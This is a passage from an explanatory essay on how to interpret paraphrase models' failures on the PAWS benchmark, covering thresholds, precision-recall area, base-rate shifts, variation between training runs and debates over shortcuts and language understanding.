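The other 54 right answers must be non-paraphrases that BERT rejected. The same calculation for a bag-of-words encoder, with an accuracy of 28.21% and an F1 of 44.01%, gives 191 accepted paraphrases and no rejected non-paraphrases. It accepted every pair. (Chen and colleagues give the size of the test set as 667, but no whole number of pairs out of 667 makes 28.21%, while 191 out of 677 does.)

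The third row of the table gives the formula's result for a BERT model that Peng and colleagues trained on QQP and both parts of PAWS.

| Model | Paraphrases accepted | Non-paraphrases accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, trained on QQP | 191 of 191 | 486 of 486 | 28.2% |
| BERT, trained on QQP | 169 of 191 | 432 of 486 | 32.9% |
| BERT, trained on QQP and PAWS | 168 of 191 | 51 of 486 | 89.1% |
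| Always "not paraphrase" | 0 of 191 | 0 of 486 | 71.8% |

The BERT model trained only on QQP accepted 88.5% of the paraphrases and 88.9% of the non-paraphrases, so its answers carried almost no information about the correct label. It beat the bag of words by rejecting 76 pairs, but 71% of those were non-paraphrases, about the same share as if it had rejected pairs at random. The model with PAWS training accepted almost the same number of paraphrases, so its whole advantage came from rejecting more non-paraphrases.

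### Moving the threshold

BERT's accuracy of 32.9% depends on a threshold of 0.5. A threshold high enough to reject every pair would raise its accuracy to 71.8% without changing the model. An accuracy far below 50% therefore shows that the threshold is badly placed for these pairs, but not whether the model can distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases. Peng and colleagues note that a model's score might fall as two sentences differ more in meaning, but not by enough to cross the threshold.

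This does not seem to be what happened to BERT. Chen and colleagues plotted its scores for the PAWS pairs and found that the paraphrases and non-paraphrases were indistinguishable. They also compared each pair's score with the score for one of its sentences paired with itself. About 42% of the paraphrases and 43% of the non-paraphrases scored higher than the exact copy. On ordinary QQP, only 1% of non-paraphrases did.

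The area under the precision-recall curve sums up every threshold in one number. Start with a threshold so high that the model accepts only its top-scoring pair, then lower it one pair at a time. Precision goes up and down along the way, while recall rises to 100%. Plotting precision against recall gives the curve. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each point where the model accepts another paraphrase:

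area = (1/P) × Σ precision at the k-th paraphrase

where P is the number of paraphrases and k runs from 1 to P. In the earlier AUROC example, the paraphrases scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the non-paraphrases 0.85 and 0.5. In descending order of score, the paraphrases come first, third and fourth. The precisions at those points are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81.

In a random ranking, about the same share of pairs are paraphrases at every threshold, so the area under the precision-recall curve is close to the base rate. The base rate for the 677 PAWS pairs is 28.2%. Zhang and colleagues report an area of 35.1% for their BERT model trained on QQP and 27.1% for the bag of words. With this many pairs, the area for a random ranking would rarely differ from 28.2% by more than four points, so BERT's scores probably contain a little information about the labels. But the improvement over chance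 is about a tenth of what a perfect ranking would achieve.

### Other models with the same training data

Models can fail to very different degrees, whereas the second premise treats failure as all or nothing. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, on ordinary QQP. They tested each model on PAWS after one pass through the training data and again after six. The table converts their accuracies, which are medians of six runs, into shares of pairs accepted.

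| Model | Passes | Accuracy, QQP | Paraphrases accepted | Non-paraphrases accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 89.4% | 93.7% | 90.7% | 3.0 points |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 91.6% | 90.1% | 78.1% | 12.0 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 89.1% | 95.0% | 81.0% | 14.0 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 91.9% | 94.8% | 76.1% | 18.7 points |
| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 6.8 points |
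| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 91.8% | 89.5% | 64.9% | 24.6 points |
| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.8% | 98.4% | 76.1% | 22.3 points |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 92.5% | 93.7% | 58.0% | 35.7 points |

The models are within four points of each other on QQP, but their ability to separate the PAWS pairs ranges from almost none to moderate. In every comparison, the larger or longer-trained model did better. Judged by accuracy alone, ELECTRA-large looks worse on PAWS than a program that always answers "not paraphrase" (56.6% against 71.8%), although it accepts paraphrases much more often than non-paraphrases.

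Which model looks more reliant on overlap also depends on the summary measure. Bandel and colleagues measure this reliance by subtracting accuracy on the non-paraphrases from accuracy on the paraphrases. After six passes, the gap is slightly larger for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base (70.9 against 68.2), even though the large model is more accurate on both labels.

### Different definitions and wrong labels

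A model may fail a test because its training data used a looser definition of paraphrase than the test does. The clearest case is MRPC. Liu and Soh cite a pair that its judges accepted as paraphrases, although one sentence reports that a stock rose $2.11 to $21.51 and the other that PG&E shares rose $1.63 to $21.03. The judges saw generic tags in place of several kinds of names and figures, which helps explain such labels. A model trained on them could learn that different numbers don't matter, and would then fail a number test for a reason that has little to do with its architecture.

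Liu and Soh found at least one mismatched name or quantity in 3,016 of MRPC's 3,900 paraphrase pairs. They repaired 476 pairs automatically by copying a quantity from one sentence into the other, and relabelled the rest as non-paraphrases. They report changing 2,064 labels, although 3,016 minus 476 is 2,540. By their count, paraphrases make up about a third of the revised dataset, MRPC-R1, compared with two-thirds of the original.

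To test whether the new labels were better, they trained DeBERTa, a stronger BERT-type model, on each version of the dataset and tested it on the Wikipedia part of PAWS. The large DeBERTa model had an F1 of 30.8% after training on MRPC and 55.2% after training on MRPC-R1, and they conclude that the revision helps models generalise. But always answering "paraphrase" gives an ordinary F1 of 61.3% on that test, higher than both. The scores make more sense if they are averages of the F1 for each label, because always answering "paraphrase" would then give 30.7%, almost exactly the MRPC result, and tossing a coin would give about 50%. On this reading, the model trained on MRPC labelled nearly every pair a paraphrase, and the new labels made it reject more pairs without making it much better at choosing which ones to reject.

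To check for a mismatch in definitions, people can relabel the failed pairs twice, once under a strict definition of paraphrase and once under a loose one. If the model's answers match the loose labels but not the strict ones, the model was using the looser definition. Such a mismatch does not explain failures on PAWS well, because Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

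Plain labelling mistakes are easiest to find among the pairs that every model fails. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on entailment 100 times, and all 100 models got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary examples wrong. Some of these have doubtful labels. One is labelled "entailment" even though the second sentence attributes a statistic to a report that the first never mentions. Mistakes like these can explain a gap of a few points, but not errors on two-thirds of PAWS.

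### Odd sentences and shifted base rates

Garbled sentences are unlikely to explain the failures on the Quora part of PAWS. Raters accepted 66% of the swapped sentences as they were, corrected 22% and rejected 12%, so few odd ones should remain. Oddness can also make a test too easy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sentences with three swaps are grammatical but make little sense, and a model could reject those as paraphrases without detecting what had changed. To check for this, a researcher can add equally odd sentences that keep the original meaning, which a model that reacts to oddness will also reject.

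A change in the base rate can also lower accuracy. Overall, 37% of pairs are paraphrases in QQP and 28% in the Quora part of PAWS. The difference is much larger among pairs with identical words, about 80% of which are paraphrases in QQP. A model with no other information about these pairs would be right to score each one 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 would then accept them all as paraphrases.

If only the base rate changes, from b to b′, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

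new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

The odds for a score p are p/(1 − p). With b = 0.80 and b′ = 0.282, old odds of about 10 to 1, a score of 0.91, become even odds. A model with well-calibrated scores for identical-word pairs in QQP would therefore need a threshold of 0.91 on PAWS.

To test whether a shift in base rate explains an accuracy gap, a researcher can choose the threshold on half of the perturbed pairs and measure accuracy on the other half, or use a measure such as AUROC that doesn't depend on the base rate. A shift in base rate alone doesn't make a model's ranking worse. BERT's ranking of the PAWS pairs was close to random, so the shift explains why it accepted so many pairs but not why it accepted paraphrases and non-paraphrases equally often.

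### Missing training examples

The scarcity of counterexamples in QQP explains more of BERT's failure, since most of the errors disappeared when researchers added PAWS pairs to the training data. Inoculation, described earlier, is the usual check for this explanation. The two BERT rows in the table above come from different studies, and Peng and colleagues used the best of five runs, but the difference between the rows is far too large for that to matter.

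Bandel and colleagues trained their models on the same QQP pairs, yet the models differed greatly on PAWS, so the number of counterexamples in the training data is not the only thing that matters. They suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples. In support, they compared how well base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa predicted words in new text, and found that the large versions were 4% to 8% better on common kinds of sentence but 15% to 33% better on improbable ones.

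### Variation between training runs

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models with the same architecture, pre-trained weights and entailment data. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66.2%.

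A researcher who trained only one model might therefore have reported that BERT makes no use of word order, or that it often detects a swap. Either report would have been misleading about BERT in general, even though it accurately described the model tested. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different states that fit the data equally well, and that nothing in the data favours the states that handle swaps correctly.

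Paraphrase models vary in a similar way. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, trained many BERT models on QQP, again changing only the random seed. They then took pairs of models and mixed their weights in different proportions:

mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

with α going from 0 to 1. For some pairs, every mixture worked about as well as the originals. For others, the mixtures in the middle made larger errors on QQP. The models fell into clusters on this basis, and a model's cluster predicted how well it would do on PAWS, even though the researchers had used only QQP to find the clusters. More training did not bring the clusters together. Models near a boundary sometimes moved to the better cluster, but models in the middle of a cluster became more settled there.

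Even ordinary scores can vary enough between training runs to matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, with standard deviations in test error of 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. It estimates that these would be 0.21 and 2.08 on an unlimited test set. Most of the variation in BERT-base thus comes from the small test set, while the BERT-large models really differ in quality.

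With a standard deviation of 2.24 points, two single runs of the same model typically differ by about 3 points (2.24 × √2 ≈ 3.2). A 3-point lead from one run of each model is therefore poor evidence that one model is better. Averaging six runs of each reduces the typical difference to 1.3 points.

### When a cue counts as a shortcut

Even if a model does rely on one cue, the cue might be legitimate. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict view that in a language-understanding task no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should predict the label by itself. They consider any such correlation spurious. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not rely on it, because it can also appear in a sarcastic review or after "not".

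They test for one by comparing the share of a label among examples with the feature, p̂, with the share expected if the feature carried no information, p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature. They apply the test to single words, but it also works for overlap. For the roughly 1,000 QQP pairs with identical words, z ≈ 28, far larger than chance would produce.

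A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, so Gardner and colleagues also tested entailment models on single words. On one large dataset, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for words strongly correlated with that label than for weakly correlated words. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose reviewers who mention pizza tend to like their meal. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a good review, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. He would worry only about features like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, because almost every word is correlated with some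 label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that these features are less common in language tasks than features that affect the label without fully determining it.

A good paraphrase model should be able to work without relying on word overlap, because rewording a sentence can lower its overlap with another while leaving their meanings the same. But it should be sensitive to an added "not", which usually changes the meaning. A model that rejects "not bad" as a paraphrase of "good" is applying a crude rule to a relevant word, which is a different fault from counting shared words.

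Gardner and colleagues also calculate that, under strong simplifying assumptions, edited examples remove these correlations only if about half the edits change the label. Two of the contrast sets described earlier roughly fit this result. For yes-or-no questions, where the typical word had a 43% chance of appearing in an edit that changed the answer, most of the correlations disappeared. For film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the correlations stayed about as common as before.

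### What a pass proves

Passing a perturbation test does not prove that a model compares meanings. Even a high score on both labels may depend on the kind of pair tested. The BERT model trained on PAWS scored 89.1% on the test set, but it became much less accurate when Peng and colleagues made one new swap in sentences from that set. Some of those swaps barely change the meaning, so some of the new errors are not real errors. Still, a model with a general grasp of word order should not have lost so much accuracy.

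Passing a test on one task is also weak evidence that a model will pass on another. After six epochs of training on entailment, a RoBERTa-large model correctly classified 92.4% of the pairs that Bandel and colleagues used to detect reliance on word overlap in that task. The same network trained on QQP still labeled 76.1% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS as paraphrases. Passing the entailment test evidently depended on the training data and was not a general property of the network.

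### Failure and understanding

Some researchers draw a broad conclusion from failures like BERT's. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) criticises a passage in which Bender and colleagues cite results on tests built to defeat models as evidence that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems based on language models. The best argument for this view is that anyone who knows English can tell, without practice on swapped sentences, that a doctor visiting a lawyer is different from a lawyer visiting a doctor. McCoy and colleagues point out that this takes only rudimentary knowledge of grammar. On this view, if a model needs thousands of examples to learn the difference, its failure still counts as evidence of poor understanding, even though a shortage of examples explains it.

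Bowman replies that such conclusions often rest on old or weak models. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool reading-comprehension systems. The best system they tested had an F1 of 81 on ordinary passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 and 69, which halved the error on the altered passages. Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also examined ten papers analysing pre-trained language models, all from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT.

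He also objects to test sets made up entirely of examples that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores 0% by construction, and similar models will also do badly, however capable they are. One could even build such a set against a careful human annotator by collecting the cases where that person disagrees with the majority. The objection applies to Shi and Huang's search for damaging word replacements, but much less to PAWS, since its makers did not select pairs by whether a paraphrase model failed on them.

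Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Under that rule, anyone citing the PAWS result should state that the 2018 model was trained only on QQP and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and that the test pairs were designed to expose reliance on word overlap. The result is strong evidence about that model and about QQP as a source of training data, but weak evidence about language models in general.

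Bender and Koller argue separately that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Bowman accepts this under some definitions of meaning, but notes that it does not predict how well a system will do on text-only tasks. A model could pass every paraphrase test and still lack meaning in this sense, so PAWS results are not evidence for or against the claim.

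### Comparisons that support a stronger conclusion

A few additions to a test would rule out most of the alternative explanations for an accuracy gap. Two of these are matching the word overlap of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, as Frias did, and giving each edited pair a counterpart with the opposite label.

Human scores show how much of a gap comes from the test itself. Subtracting the human gap from the model's gap gives

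net gap = (model, ordinary − model, edited) − (people, ordinary − people, edited)

On the film reviews in the contrast sets, BERT's accuracy fell by 9.6 points and people's by 0.4, a difference of 9.2 points. In a paraphrase test, the people used for comparison should not have written or labelled the items they answer, and they should use the same definition of paraphrase as the annotators.

Claims about an architecture need results from several training runs, with the range reported as well as the average. If every run of one architecture fails and every run of another passes on the same training data, the architecture is a plausible cause. When accuracy varies from 0% to 66% across runs of a single architecture, as BERT's did on swapped subjects and objects, the training data does not determine how well the model learns the distinction.

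A researcher who claims that a model has learned to compare meanings also has to test it on edits absent from its training data. Gardner and colleagues suggest using different procedures to make the training and test examples, so that a model can't benefit from learning the habits of one program or one group of writers. For example, a researcher could test a model trained on the word swaps in PAWS on sentences that people reordered by hand, and then on sentences with antonyms and changed numbers.
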